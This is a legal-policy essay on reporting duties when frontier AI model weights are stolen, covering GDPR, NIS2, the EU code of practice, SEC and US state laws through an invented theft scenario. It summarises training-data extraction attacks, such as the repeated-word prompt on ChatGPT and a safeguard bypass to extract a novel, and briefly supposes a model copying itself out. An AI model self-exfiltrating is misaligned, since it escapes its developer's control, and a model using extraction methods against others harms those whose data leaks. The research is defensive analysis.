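Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A thief who copies a file of personal data therefore causes a breach even though the company still has the original. A breach can involve just one person's data and doesn't have to harm anyone.

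The GDPR divides duties between "controllers", which decide why and how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle it on a controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a controller must notify a data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. It need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, for example through identity theft or damage to their reputation, but it must still keep an internal record. The notification covers the likely consequences, the controller's response and, where possible, the approximate number of people affected, and the controller can supply these details in stages.

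If the risk to people is likely to be high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay. The controller doesn't have to do this if the thief can't read the data, for example because the files are encrypted and the key is safe. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

A processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay and does not notify the authority itself. The controller's 72 hours to notify the authority generally start when the processor tells it of the breach.

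A developer whose main establishment is in an EU country can usually report a cross-border breach to that country's authority alone. A developer with no EU establishment must notify the authority in each country where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in the EU. Under NIS2, by contrast, a foreign cloud provider deals with the country where its representative is based. Failing to report a personal data breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

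### When the thief takes more than the weights

Ordinary breach law applies if the thief also accesses files about people. An intruder with broad access to the servers that run a chatbot may be able to read users' conversations as well as copy the weights. Because people discuss their illnesses, marriages and legal problems with chatbots, a theft of readable conversations would probably require notice to the users as well as to the authority. The developer might have to report even if its logs did not show that the thief copied any conversations, because unauthorised access is enough.

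The developer is normally the controller for its own consumer chatbot. When a business sends its customers' data to a model through an API, the business is usually the controller and the developer its processor. After a break-in, the developer might have to alert thousands of businesses, each of which would then have 72 hours to notify an authority unless it judged that the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The developer would also be the controller for any staff files copied by a thief who got in through an engineer's laptop.

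Training data is harder to assess because developers collect much of it from public web pages. Copying it without permission is still a breach if it contains personal data. But in general guidance, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives the disclosure of already public information as an example of a breach that may be unlikely to pose a risk. A developer could rely on this guidance for a copy of Wikipedia, but would have more difficulty doing so for pages that their owners have since deleted, and could not do so for private messages or licensed medical records.

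### Whether the weights themselves count

If the thief takes only the weights, the developer must first decide whether they contain personal data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. It usually learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. It may then reproduce somebody's address word for word, even though nobody could find that address by reading the numbers in the weight files.

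*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI), makes the fullest argument that weights contain no personal data. It begins by explaining that models break text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for Mia Müller, only numerical relationships that make "ller" more likely than some other fragments to follow "Mü".

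The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The Hamburg authority argued that each of these points to a particular person or something connected with them, whereas text fragments and the relationships between them do not. On this view, a theft of weights alone could never be a personal data breach, even if the thief could easily use the model to produce someone's address. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

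The Hamburg authority also argued more narrowly that extracting training data takes expertise, that the attacker needs the original data to check the results, and that breaking through a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. These points matter because the Court disregards ways of identifying people that the law prohibits or that require disproportionate time, cost and labour.

The argument about fragments would also imply that ordinary documents contain no personal data. A computer stores every document as small units that refer to nobody on their own, and a compressed file looks nothing like the letter inside it. The test should be whether someone can recover the information. The Hamburg authority answered a version of this objection by pointing out that encrypted text has a key that restores it completely, while no key restores all of a model's training data. But there would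 be a breach even if only one person's medical history were recoverable.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because information can relate to a person even when a machine encodes it in a form that hides the connection. Models designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, always contain it. Authorities must assess other models case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including someone who was never supposed to have the model.

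In a flowchart, the French authority CNIL (2026) presumes that a model is anonymous if its training data contained no personal data. Otherwise, the developer will usually have to attack its own model to check whether personal data can be extracted. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs, including duplicated or unusual records in the training data, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, and further training on personal data. The leading developers' models show several of these signs. Germany's federal authority, BfDI (2025), also accepts that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

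Even the Hamburg authority may have abandoned its position that language models fall outside the definition of personal data. In May 2025, a consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch, a law professor, reports in *AI hot mess* that the Hamburg commissioner told the court he no longer held this view. Pesch relied on two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the consumer organisation's side. The official minutes record only that the commissioner made a statement. A few days later, the authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models. That wording does not settle whether the authority has changed its position, since data can influence a model without being stored in it.

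The Cologne court let Meta go ahead, but it ruled on whether the training was lawful, not on what a thief would obtain by copying the trained model. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether weights can be personal data. Two copyright judgments from November 2025 differ on the related question of whether a model contains copies of its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. In London, the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Copyright law has its own tests, but the Munich reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg argument about fragments.

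### How much researchers have extracted

Under the EDPB's approach, whether stolen weights contain personal data depends largely on how easily someone could extract it from the particular model. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT in 2023, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked the chatbot to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers compared the output with about nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, about 17% contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

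HmbBfDI objected that the $200 covered only the queries and left out the researchers' time, their expertise and the comparison with the training data. This objection is fair for an ordinary user but less convincing for a criminal group or intelligence agency that has managed to steal a frontier model. The method also became much easier to copy once the researchers had published it.

Later commercial models have also reproduced long texts. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues published *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave four models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned about 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue.

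These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would reveal a private person's details, because a famous novel appears in many copies and quotations across the web, while someone's home address may appear once. Developers also try to remove duplicates and personal details before training. Pesch notes that most results do not carry over from one model or type of text to another. Still, the experiments show that a model can contain a lot of recoverable text that never appears in normal use.

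### Why a thief with the weights has an advantage

Someone who has the weights can see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token. Commercial services usually reveal few or none of these probabilities. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used these probabilities to study models whose weights are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated its chance of producing exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to have a better than even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage. It had memorised much less of most other books.

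A customer would have to request the same passage many times to estimate such a chance, but a thief could calculate it directly. A thief who knew a person's name and had several possible addresses could also compare the probability the model assigned to each. This could narrow the search, though a high probability would not prove that an address was right.

The developer's filters and account checks don't protect a stolen copy either. OpenAI could block the repeated-word trick on its own service once it learned of it, but not on a copy someone else was running. The thief can also train the model further to weaken the chatbot behaviour that normally keeps memorised text hidden. In the ChatGPT experiment, the attack made the model produce training data about 150 times as often as in ordinary use.

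The EDPB warns that controls on a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data. In draft guidelines on collecting training data from the web, the EDPB (2026) expects developers both to filter outputs and to make the model itself resistant to privacy attacks, at least for sensitive data such as health information. Only the second measure still protects people after the weights are stolen.

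Models often invent plausible details, so a thief without the training data may be unable to tell a real phone number from an invented one. This makes the extracted information less valuable but does not remove the risk, because false claims about a real person can also harm that person.

### How the theft can change the answer

The same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another, because they have different means of identifying people. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, explains that the means available to cybercriminals, rogue employees and foreign intelligence agencies can all be relevant. A company may generally assume that others will obey the law, but not if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. This weakens the Hamburg authority's argument about illegal methods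 of extraction, because someone who has broken into a developer's servers is unlikely to refrain from extracting personal data because German law forbids it.

If a company treated data as anonymous because certain information was secret, and a security incident exposes that information, the draft expressly requires the company to reassess the data and consider whether Articles 33 and 34 apply. For example, a developer might have concluded that its model was anonymous because outsiders could reach it only through a well-filtered chatbot, but that reason no longer holds if a thief copies the weights.

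A careful developer should not have relied on secrecy alone, since the EDPB's 2024 opinion told authorities to consider direct access and unintended disclosure. CNIL allows a developer to put a model that isn't anonymous inside a system with strong safeguards, so that using the system may fall outside the GDPR. But one of those safeguards is that no user can reach or recover the model itself. If the weights were stolen, the developer would already know that the model could reveal personal data.

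According to the EDPB, a company that processes information on another's behalf must treat it as personal data if it is personal data for the controller. If a model's weights are personal data for the developer, a cloud host that stores them would therefore have to tell the developer about a theft without undue delay, even if the host could not extract any personal data from them.

### Whether the developer would have to notify

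Even if the stolen weights contain personal data, the developer does not have to notify if the theft is unlikely to put people at risk. For a general-purpose model, the developer could argue that most of what the model memorised is already on the web, where a thief could find it more easily with a search engine. That argument is good for a politician's biography but weaker for an old forum post that its author has deleted, or for private chats used in training. A developer would have a reasonable case for not notifying if its tests for memorised data had found only well-known public facts, but not if it had never run such tests.

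A specialised model can be much more dangerous to the people in its training data. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a model trained on public text and trains it further on medical reports with the patients' names replaced. If simple queries extract some of the public text, the hospital can assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or run harder tests to find out. It would want to finish those tests before any theft. If a thief could recover the reports and identify the patients, the hospital would probably have to warn them.

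CNIL also says that if someone extracts personal data from a model its developer had thought anonymous, the developer must consider whether there has been a breach, notify CNIL within 72 hours if people are likely to be at risk, and tell those people if the risk is high. The developer is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and an unforeseeable new technique defeated it. In serious cases, CNIL may order the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. That would protect people who use the official version, but not those whose data is in a stolen copy.

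Seventy-two hours is too short to find out what a frontier model has memorised. The developer could send a first notification and add the results later, though it might never be able to say how many people were affected. If the risk turned out to be high, it would probably have to announce the breach publicly, because it could not list the individuals. A developer that decided not to notify would need records to support its decision. Under the 2024 opinion, if an authority can't confirm from the documentation that a model is anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

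Developers also have a reason to avoid notifying. If a developer tells an authority that a stolen model contains personal data, it would struggle to deny this when somebody asks it to delete their data from the model. The EDPB acknowledges that personal data can't easily be removed from a trained model. Some developers might therefore prefer to argue that no personal data breach has occurred, particularly while the courts have not settled the question.

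### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. It would give companies 96 hours to report GDPR breaches, require reports only of high-risk ones, and narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

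For stolen weights, the change would matter most when the thief can identify people whom the developer can't. Suppose a model has memorised medical reports without names, and a foreign intelligence agency that steals the weights can match the reports to patients using another stolen database. Under the EDPB's current approach, this ability could help make the weights personal data. Under the proposal, the developer could argue that only its own ability to identify the patients counted. The change would make little difference to a memorised name and phone number, because the developer can identify the person as easily as the thief can.

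The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new, narrower definition. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, keeps the existing definition in its position. The new definition could therefore become law only if the Council accepted it in negotiations with the European Parliament.

### Why US breach laws rarely cover weights

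All 50 US states have data breach laws, but these generally protect specified kinds of information instead of anything that relates to a person. California's law requires a business to notify residents if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. The law defines this as a person's first name or initial and surname together with at least one item from a list:

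- a Social Security, driver's licence or other government identification number;
- a financial account or card number, with any code needed to use it;
- medical or health insurance information;
- biometric or genetic data;
- data from automated number plate readers.

A username or email address also counts if the thief obtains it with a password or security answer that opens the account. Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents, with limited exceptions. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a copy of the notice to the state attorney general within 15 days of notifying them.

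The personal details that researchers have recovered from models are mostly names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. No combination of these is on California's list. A model could memorise a name next to a Social Security number, perhaps from an older leak posted online. But the developer would have to notify only if it reasonably believed that the stolen weights included such a pair for a particular Californian, and it would seldom know this unless its own tests had found one. In the EU, the theft of a memorised name and phone number can be enough to count as a breach.

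In 2024, California amended its main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to say that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data. However, the amendment did not change the separate definition of personal information in the state's breach notification law. Californians may therefore have privacy rights over what a model has memorised about them without having a right to be told when its weights are stolen.

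A theft that included other files could easily trigger the California law. Staff records contain Social Security numbers, and users' conversations may combine their names with medical information. If poor security led to the theft of such data, the people affected could sue for damages of roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a financial loss. For a chatbot with millions of Californian users, those claims could total far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under the state's AI law.

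## One theft followed through every regime

This case is invented. A US developer is listed on Nasdaq and sells access to its flagship model as a cloud service in the EU and to several US federal agencies. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and has signed the EU's code of practice. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff in California establish that an intruder has copied the model's weights from a rented cloud server. The intruder logged in with an engineer's stolen password.

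Engineers had been using the server to test the model on a sample of conversations from the company's consumer chatbot. Some of the users live in Europe and some in California. The intruder opened the unencrypted folder of conversations, but the logs do not show whether it was copied. The company's government work runs on other machines. On Wednesday 3 March, the company decides that the theft is material to its shareholders. As far as anyone knows, nobody is hurt.

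Companies usually learn about a break-in gradually, and the laws' reporting deadlines run from slightly different points. In this example, the developer becomes aware of the theft at 09:00 on Monday for the purposes of every law, so that the duties can be compared. Its European office is in a country that has put NIS2 into national law.

### What is due, and when

Hours are in Californian time. Where the trigger is not met, the date in brackets is the one that would have applied.

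| Duty | Trigger met? | Due | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | Yes: theft of trade secrets | Tue 2 March, 09:00 | National CSIRT | No, but the authorities can publicise the incident |
| NIS2, full notification | Yes | Thu 4 March, 09:00 | National CSIRT | Same |
| GDPR, notice to the authority | Yes: access to readable conversations | Thu 4 March, 09:00 | Data protection authority | No |
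| GDPR, notice to users | Probably: high risk to the people concerned | Without undue delay | Affected users | In practice, yes |
| CIRCIA | Conditional: only if the final rule is in force and resembles the proposal | Thu 4 March, 09:00 | CISA | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes: exfiltration of weights | Sat 6 March, 09:00 on the strictest count | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | No |
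| AI Act, Article 55, apart from the code | Doubtful: no clear harm on the Act's list | Without undue delay | AI Office | No |
| Item 1.05 | Yes: judged material on 3 March | Tue 9 March, 14:30 (17:30 Eastern) | SEC's public database | Yes |
| California breach law | Open: depends on whether the intruder acquired names with listed details, such as medical information | Wed 31 March | Residents; also the attorney general if more than 500 are notified | In practice, yes |
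| California SB 53 | No: nobody is injured | (Tue 16 March) | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York and Illinois AI laws | No: nobody is injured | (Thu 4 March, 09:00) | State offices; in Illinois, also the attorney general | No |
| Defence contract clause | No: no defence information on the server | (Thu 4 March, 09:00) | Defense Department | No |
| Proposed rule for civilian contractors (June 2026 version, which allows 72 hours) | No: no controlled information on the server, and the rule may not be final | (Thu 4 March, 09:00) | Contact at each agency | No |
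| Cyber Resilience Act | No: an internal test server and a stolen password | (Tue 2 March, 09:00) | CSIRT and ENISA | No |

The duties under NIS2, the GDPR, the EU code and Item 1.05 clearly apply. If the developer uses all the time allowed, it will submit seven documents by 4 April, not counting letters to users. Five are the first reports in the table. The sixth is an update to the AI Office, due by 3 April if the incident is still unresolved, and the seventh is the final NIS2 report, due on 4 April.

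The AI Office knows the most about frontier models, but it is the last European authority to hear of the theft. The company warns the national CSIRT on Tuesday and notifies the data protection authority on Thursday, but has until Saturday to report to the AI Office. That first report is fuller than those to the other two authorities. According to the code's text in *AI Act Documents*, it must set out the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any recommendation the company has for what the AI Office should do.

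CIRCIA might apply by then. The White House's review of the rule could last until 30 December 2026, and under US law a rule this costly generally can't take effect until at least 60 days after publication. If CISA published it on 30 December, the rule could be in force on 28 February, the day before the discovery, though CISA may well give companies longer to prepare. Mascellino notes that when CISA announced its expanded reporting form in November, it did not say whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA.

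Without CIRCIA, the only federal filing the developer must make is the one to the SEC. It would not have to tell the US government about the theft until 9 March, and that filing would be public. The developer would probably call the FBI on the first day, but no law in the table requires it to.

Letters to users could reveal the break-in before the SEC filing does. If the developer wrote to European users on Friday 5 March, the news would be on social media within hours, two business days before the SEC's deadline. Shareholders who used the chatbot would hear before other shareholders. A careful company would file with the SEC on the day it sent the letters.

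Assuming a single moment of awareness also leaves out the cloud host's role. *Four clocks, one incident* (Chatzitheodorou, August 2026), a paper on overlapping EU duties for medical software, observes that the data centre is often the first to know about an incident and the first to describe it. Suppose the developer's host had confirmed the theft on Saturday 27 February. The host might have had to send its own NIS2 early warning on Sunday, before the developer knew anything. The CSIRT could then receive two accounts of the theft from companies that each have a reason to blame the other.

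### Changing one fact at a time

The counts below treat each law as one report, however many updates follow, and leave out letters to users under the GDPR.

| Changed fact | Clearly required | Possibly required as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4: Item 1.05, NIS2, GDPR, EU code | 2: CIRCIA, California breach law |
| The company is unlisted | 3: NIS2, GDPR, EU code | 2: CIRCIA, California breach law |
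| Only weights were taken | 3: Item 1.05, NIS2, EU code | 2: CIRCIA, GDPR |
| The intruder reached the model through a supplier and copied no weights | 0 | 4: CIRCIA, NIS2, EU code, Item 1.05 |
| The model copied itself out | 3: Item 1.05, NIS2, EU code | 6: GDPR, CIRCIA, California breach law, three state AI laws |
| Someone is injured | 7: Item 1.05, NIS2, GDPR, EU code, three state AI laws | 2: CIRCIA, California breach law |

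**The company is unlisted.** All the clearly required reports then go to European authorities. If CIRCIA is not in force and the intruder did not acquire the conversations, the developer might not have to report the theft to any American authority. OpenAI could be in roughly this position if it is still private in March.

If the server held no conversations and the thief took only the weights, California's breach law would almost certainly not apply. The GDPR still might, if the weights contain personal data. The developer would have until Thursday morning to decide whether they do and whether the theft puts anyone at risk.

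**The intruder reached the model through a supplier and copied no weights.** Something similar happened to Anthropic in April 2026. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since.

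According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access to it. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment.

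None of these accounts alleges that the group copied the weights, so this was unauthorised use, not weight theft. The intruder in the invented case might do the same, using a supplier's login that allows requests to the model but not access to the weight files or other people's conversations. No law would then clearly require a report, even though the intruder might have spent weeks using a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

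Each of the four possible reports depends on a doubtful point:

- *CIRCIA.* The proposed third-party test covers any unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, however slight. But if a supplier's employee simply lends out a valid login, it is debatable whether anyone has "compromised" the supplier.
- *EU code.* Sending requests to a model does not remove its weights from storage. However, the code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches "including" exfiltration, and its glossary defines that word as introducing a non-exhaustive list. The AI Office could therefore count prolonged use of a restricted model as a serious breach.
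- *NIS2.* A model's answers reveal little about the exact values of its weights, so the trade-secret criterion fits poorly. The developer might still have to report if its investigation could cost more than €500,000.
- *Item 1.05.* The developer can cancel the login and still has exclusive control of the weights. Its shareholders might care only if customers lost confidence in its security.

But if the supplier's login opens the storage where the weights are kept, reports under both the EU code and NIS2 would be due, even if the intruder copies nothing. The EU code counts access to stored weights as exfiltration, and NIS2 covers incidents that could have led to the loss of trade secrets. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has to find out quickly whether an outsider could only use the model or could also reach its files, since a report that an outsider "accessed the model" could mean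 either.

**The model copied itself out.** The EU code applies even more clearly here than to a theft by a human. The three state AI laws might apply through their deception category, even without an injury. If so, reports would be due in New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and in California by Tuesday 16 March. But a model that only used permissions it already had might not have deceived anyone.

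It is less certain in this variation that the developer has a personal data breach under the GDPR. The engineers had given the model the conversations to read, so its access was authorised. There would be a breach if the model took the conversations with it, or perhaps if the weights it copied contained personal data.

**Someone is injured.** Suppose the developer learns on the same Monday that the thief used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. All three state AI laws now apply. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 09:00 on Tuesday.

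The injury adds three reports, all to states. It makes no difference under CIRCIA's proposed tests, which concern the developer's own systems and operations. Nor does it change the EU code's deadline, because the deadline for the theft is already shorter than those for injuries and deaths. That deadline would become earlier, Wednesday 3 March, only if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

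The hospital might report to the states before the developer does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like the California and Illinois laws, requires a reporting channel that members of the public can use too. The hospital would know about the injury first, though it might not know whose model the attackers had used.

### Different kinds of harm

The laws in this case protect different things, so they measure harm differently. State AI laws are about physical injury and catastrophe, and Item 1.05 is about investors. NIS2 and CIRCIA mainly protect important services and the systems behind them, while the GDPR protects the people whose personal data is involved. As a result, accurate statements about the same theft can seem contradictory. A developer could tell the SEC that the theft is material and, in the same week, record for the data protection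 authority that the stolen weights are unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Better drafting would not remove this difference, and legislators should not try to. The theft of a retired model that can help build a biological weapon might matter little to shareholders but a great deal to the police. The exposure of 300 private conversations is serious for the 300 people affected but of little interest to the AI Office. A single test would either miss some of these cases or send every authority many reports it could not use.

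The injury condition in the state AI laws is different, because the laws' purpose does not require it. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature wrote that incident reports are essential to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". New York's findings use almost the same words. A stolen frontier model is an emerging risk even before anyone misuses it, so legislators could close this gap with better drafting, such as the risk test that New York abandoned, without changing the laws' purpose.

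### What "incident" and "access" mean

The laws also use different words for a reportable event. It must be a "critical safety incident" in the three states, a "serious incident" under the EU code, a "significant" one under NIS2, a "substantial" one under CIRCIA, a "severe" one under the Cyber Resilience Act and a "material" one for the SEC. Although these adjectives mean much the same outside the law, the theft in the invented case is significant, material and probably substantial, but not critical or severe.

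"Access" and "exfiltration" cause more practical trouble because engineers use these words too. Suppose the security team tells the company's lawyers that there was "unauthorised access to the weights, no exfiltration". An engineer would mean that the intruder opened the storage but took nothing out. The EU code counts that as exfiltration, so the five-day reporting period may have started. The state laws treat access and exfiltration as separate acts but require an injury for both. Access to the conversations is enough for a breach under the GDPR, whereas California's breach law requires that someone acquired the data.

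Better drafting could remove most of this confusion. The laws need different thresholds because they have different purposes, but they could use the same terms for the same facts. For the weights, investigators need to establish only whether an intruder could reach the files, opened them, copied them, altered them or used the running model. Legislators could define these terms once and state which ones matter under each law. The security team could then write one description of what happened, and lawyers would not have to translate it for each authority.

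### First reports that turn out to be wrong

The developer has to send its first report after one day and most of the others within five, while it is still learning what the intruder did. Suppose all its reports describe a break-in at a single server. On Wednesday 10 March, the day after the SEC filing, investigators discover that the intruder had also reached a second server and copied the conversations.

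Chatzitheodorou warns that the first filing may become the official record against which others judge every later notification, customer message and explanation to a regulator, and thinks this is a bigger practical risk than the deadlines themselves. In this case the first filing is the NIS2 early warning, which a tired security team might write in an hour on Monday night. If it states that "no customer data was affected", that will be hard to reconcile with the letters users receive a few days later.

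The laws also differ in whether and how soon the developer must correct its mistake. If CIRCIA applied, the developer would have to update CISA promptly. It would have to update the data protection authority without undue further delay. It would probably also have to correct an SEC filing that had been wrong when made. The AI Office might not receive the correction until the update due on 3 April, or the CSIRT until the final report on 4 April. In the variation with an injury, the California, New York and Illinois laws provide that the developer "may" file an amended report, but do not require it to.

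For several weeks, different authorities could have different accounts of the theft. The CSIRT might tell other countries that one server was affected when the data protection authority already knew of two. Someone suing the company could later present the differences as evidence of concealment, even if each report was accurate when the company sent it.

Fast warnings will contain some mistakes however the laws are drafted, because a 24-hour report that had to be complete would be either late or useless. But legislators could require companies to correct their reports equally promptly under every law, and protect those that make honest mistakes. Some of the laws already do part of this. The EU code lets a signatory record that it does not yet have certain information, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk excludes statements that were reasonable and made in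 good faith.

A developer can also reduce the risk itself by keeping one dated record of the facts and drawing every report from it. Each report could then state what the company had confirmed by a particular hour, what it suspected and what it did not know. For example, "As of 08:00 on Tuesday, we have found no evidence that the intruder copied conversations" remains true even if the company finds such evidence on the following Wednesday, unlike "The intruder did not copy conversations."

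### Public filings and confidential reports

On Thursday 4 March, the developer sends confidential reports to authorities that may want to track the thief. Five days later, it has to disclose the theft publicly. According to an overview of US reporting rules on Mondaq, disclosure on the SEC's timetable can alert attackers too early and conflicts with the protected reporting that CIRCIA is meant to provide. Even without technical details, the filing would warn the thief that the theft had been discovered.

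The US Attorney General could postpone the SEC filing, initially until 8 April. The FBI handles requests for a delay and, according to the Mondaq overview, will not process one unless the company makes it immediately after deciding that the incident is material. The developer would therefore have to request the delay on Wednesday 3 March.

Even a successful request would delay only the SEC filing. The Attorney General's decision would not bind European data protection authorities or delay letters to European users, although the GDPR's recitals recognise that early disclosure can hamper an investigation. California's breach law has its own provision for delay at the request of law enforcement. The developer could therefore have permission to delay telling its shareholders about the theft while still having to tell thousands of chatbot users that someone had broken into its servers.

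The basic conflict comes from the laws' different purposes. Investors need to receive the same news at the same time, while a confidential report is useful partly because few people see it. Lawmakers could still align the exceptions. In the United States, the law could let one decision to delay disclosure on security grounds suspend every public notice about an incident. American and European authorities would have to agree to respect each other's decisions.

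If someone is injured, all three states may also pass the developer's confidential report to other government bodies. When they do, California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, whereas New York's office "may consider" them "at its discretion". New York's act, however, expressly exempts the forwarded report from public-records requests. These differences serve no obvious purpose, since the three laws otherwise use nearly the same text, and the legislatures could remove them by copying the stronger protection from each.

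## One report accepted for another in US law

After a theft, a developer would have less to file if one authority accepted a report already sent to another, which lawyers call deemed compliance. This could apply to stolen weights in two ways. CIRCIA lets some reports to other federal agencies replace the one to CISA, and the California, New York and Illinois AI laws let certain federal reporting rules replace their own. Neither would have saved the developer in the invented case much work.

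### The evidence of duplication

In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave Congress an inventory of federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. CIRCIA required the inventory and created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of agencies, to compile it. The leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed, according to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023). So did dozens of companies and associations, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023).

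The council found 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies, and seven more under consideration. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes the inventory's count of 13 separate forms and 10 websites. Only three of the 22 agencies accepted another agency's form.

The council also drafted a common standard for agencies to adopt. Under its model definition, a company would report an incident that leads, or could reasonably lead, to any of four results:

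- a substantial loss of a network's confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- disruption of the company's business or services;
- exposure of nonpublic personal information about a significant number of people;
- potential operational disruption to other critical infrastructure.

Under the council's definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, as it would under CISA's later proposal. Unlike CISA's proposed tests, the council's definition also covers potential disruption to other organisations, so the theft of a model that could help hackers shut down a power grid might qualify before anyone used the model in an attack.

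The council's model deadline is 72 hours after the company reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. Agencies could set shorter deadlines for threats to public health or safety, and longer ones for some data breaches. The model form has a common set of questions, and an agency could add its own module. The council also wanted agencies to let companies delay public notices for law enforcement or national security reasons.

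Some agencies can't adopt these models because statutes fix their definitions or deadlines, so the council asked Congress to let them depart from those statutes. By May 2026, DHS had not reported what it had done about the council's recommendations, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

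GAO made its own count for that review, which it published in July 2026. It searched the federal regulations for terms such as "cyber incident reporting", consulted the DHS inventory and public comments, and had lawyers check the results. It found 117 cybersecurity regulations, 48 of which require companies to report incidents. DHS counted individual requirements, while GAO mostly counted whole parts of the federal code, so GAO's total does not show that the number of duties has grown since 2023. GAO calls the duplication only "potential". It checked whether several rules require the same type of report, not how often companies send the same facts twice.

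None of the rules on GAO's list was written for AI developers. GAO places 15 regulations in the information technology sector, and the seven that require incident reports are all contracting rules, from agencies such as NASA and the Department of Transportation. Two more reporting rules, the SEC's and an export-control rule, apply to every sector. The export-control rule comes closest to AI because it includes guidelines for data centres seeking approval to receive controlled US technology. Little on the list would apply to a developer with no federal contracts and no public shareholders. The list omits the state AI laws because GAO looked only at federal rules.

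GAO also held three panel discussions with industry. Participants in the first, which GAO reported in July 2025, complained that agencies lacked standard definitions. GAO writes that they hoped the CIRCIA rule would help streamline other regulations, and that in the long term they wanted a single body with authority over the agencies that enforce cybersecurity rules. According to the news site MeriTalk, participants in the second panel, reported in March 2026, came from seven infrastructure sectors and saw little progress. Several participants in these two panels said reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to respond to the incident.

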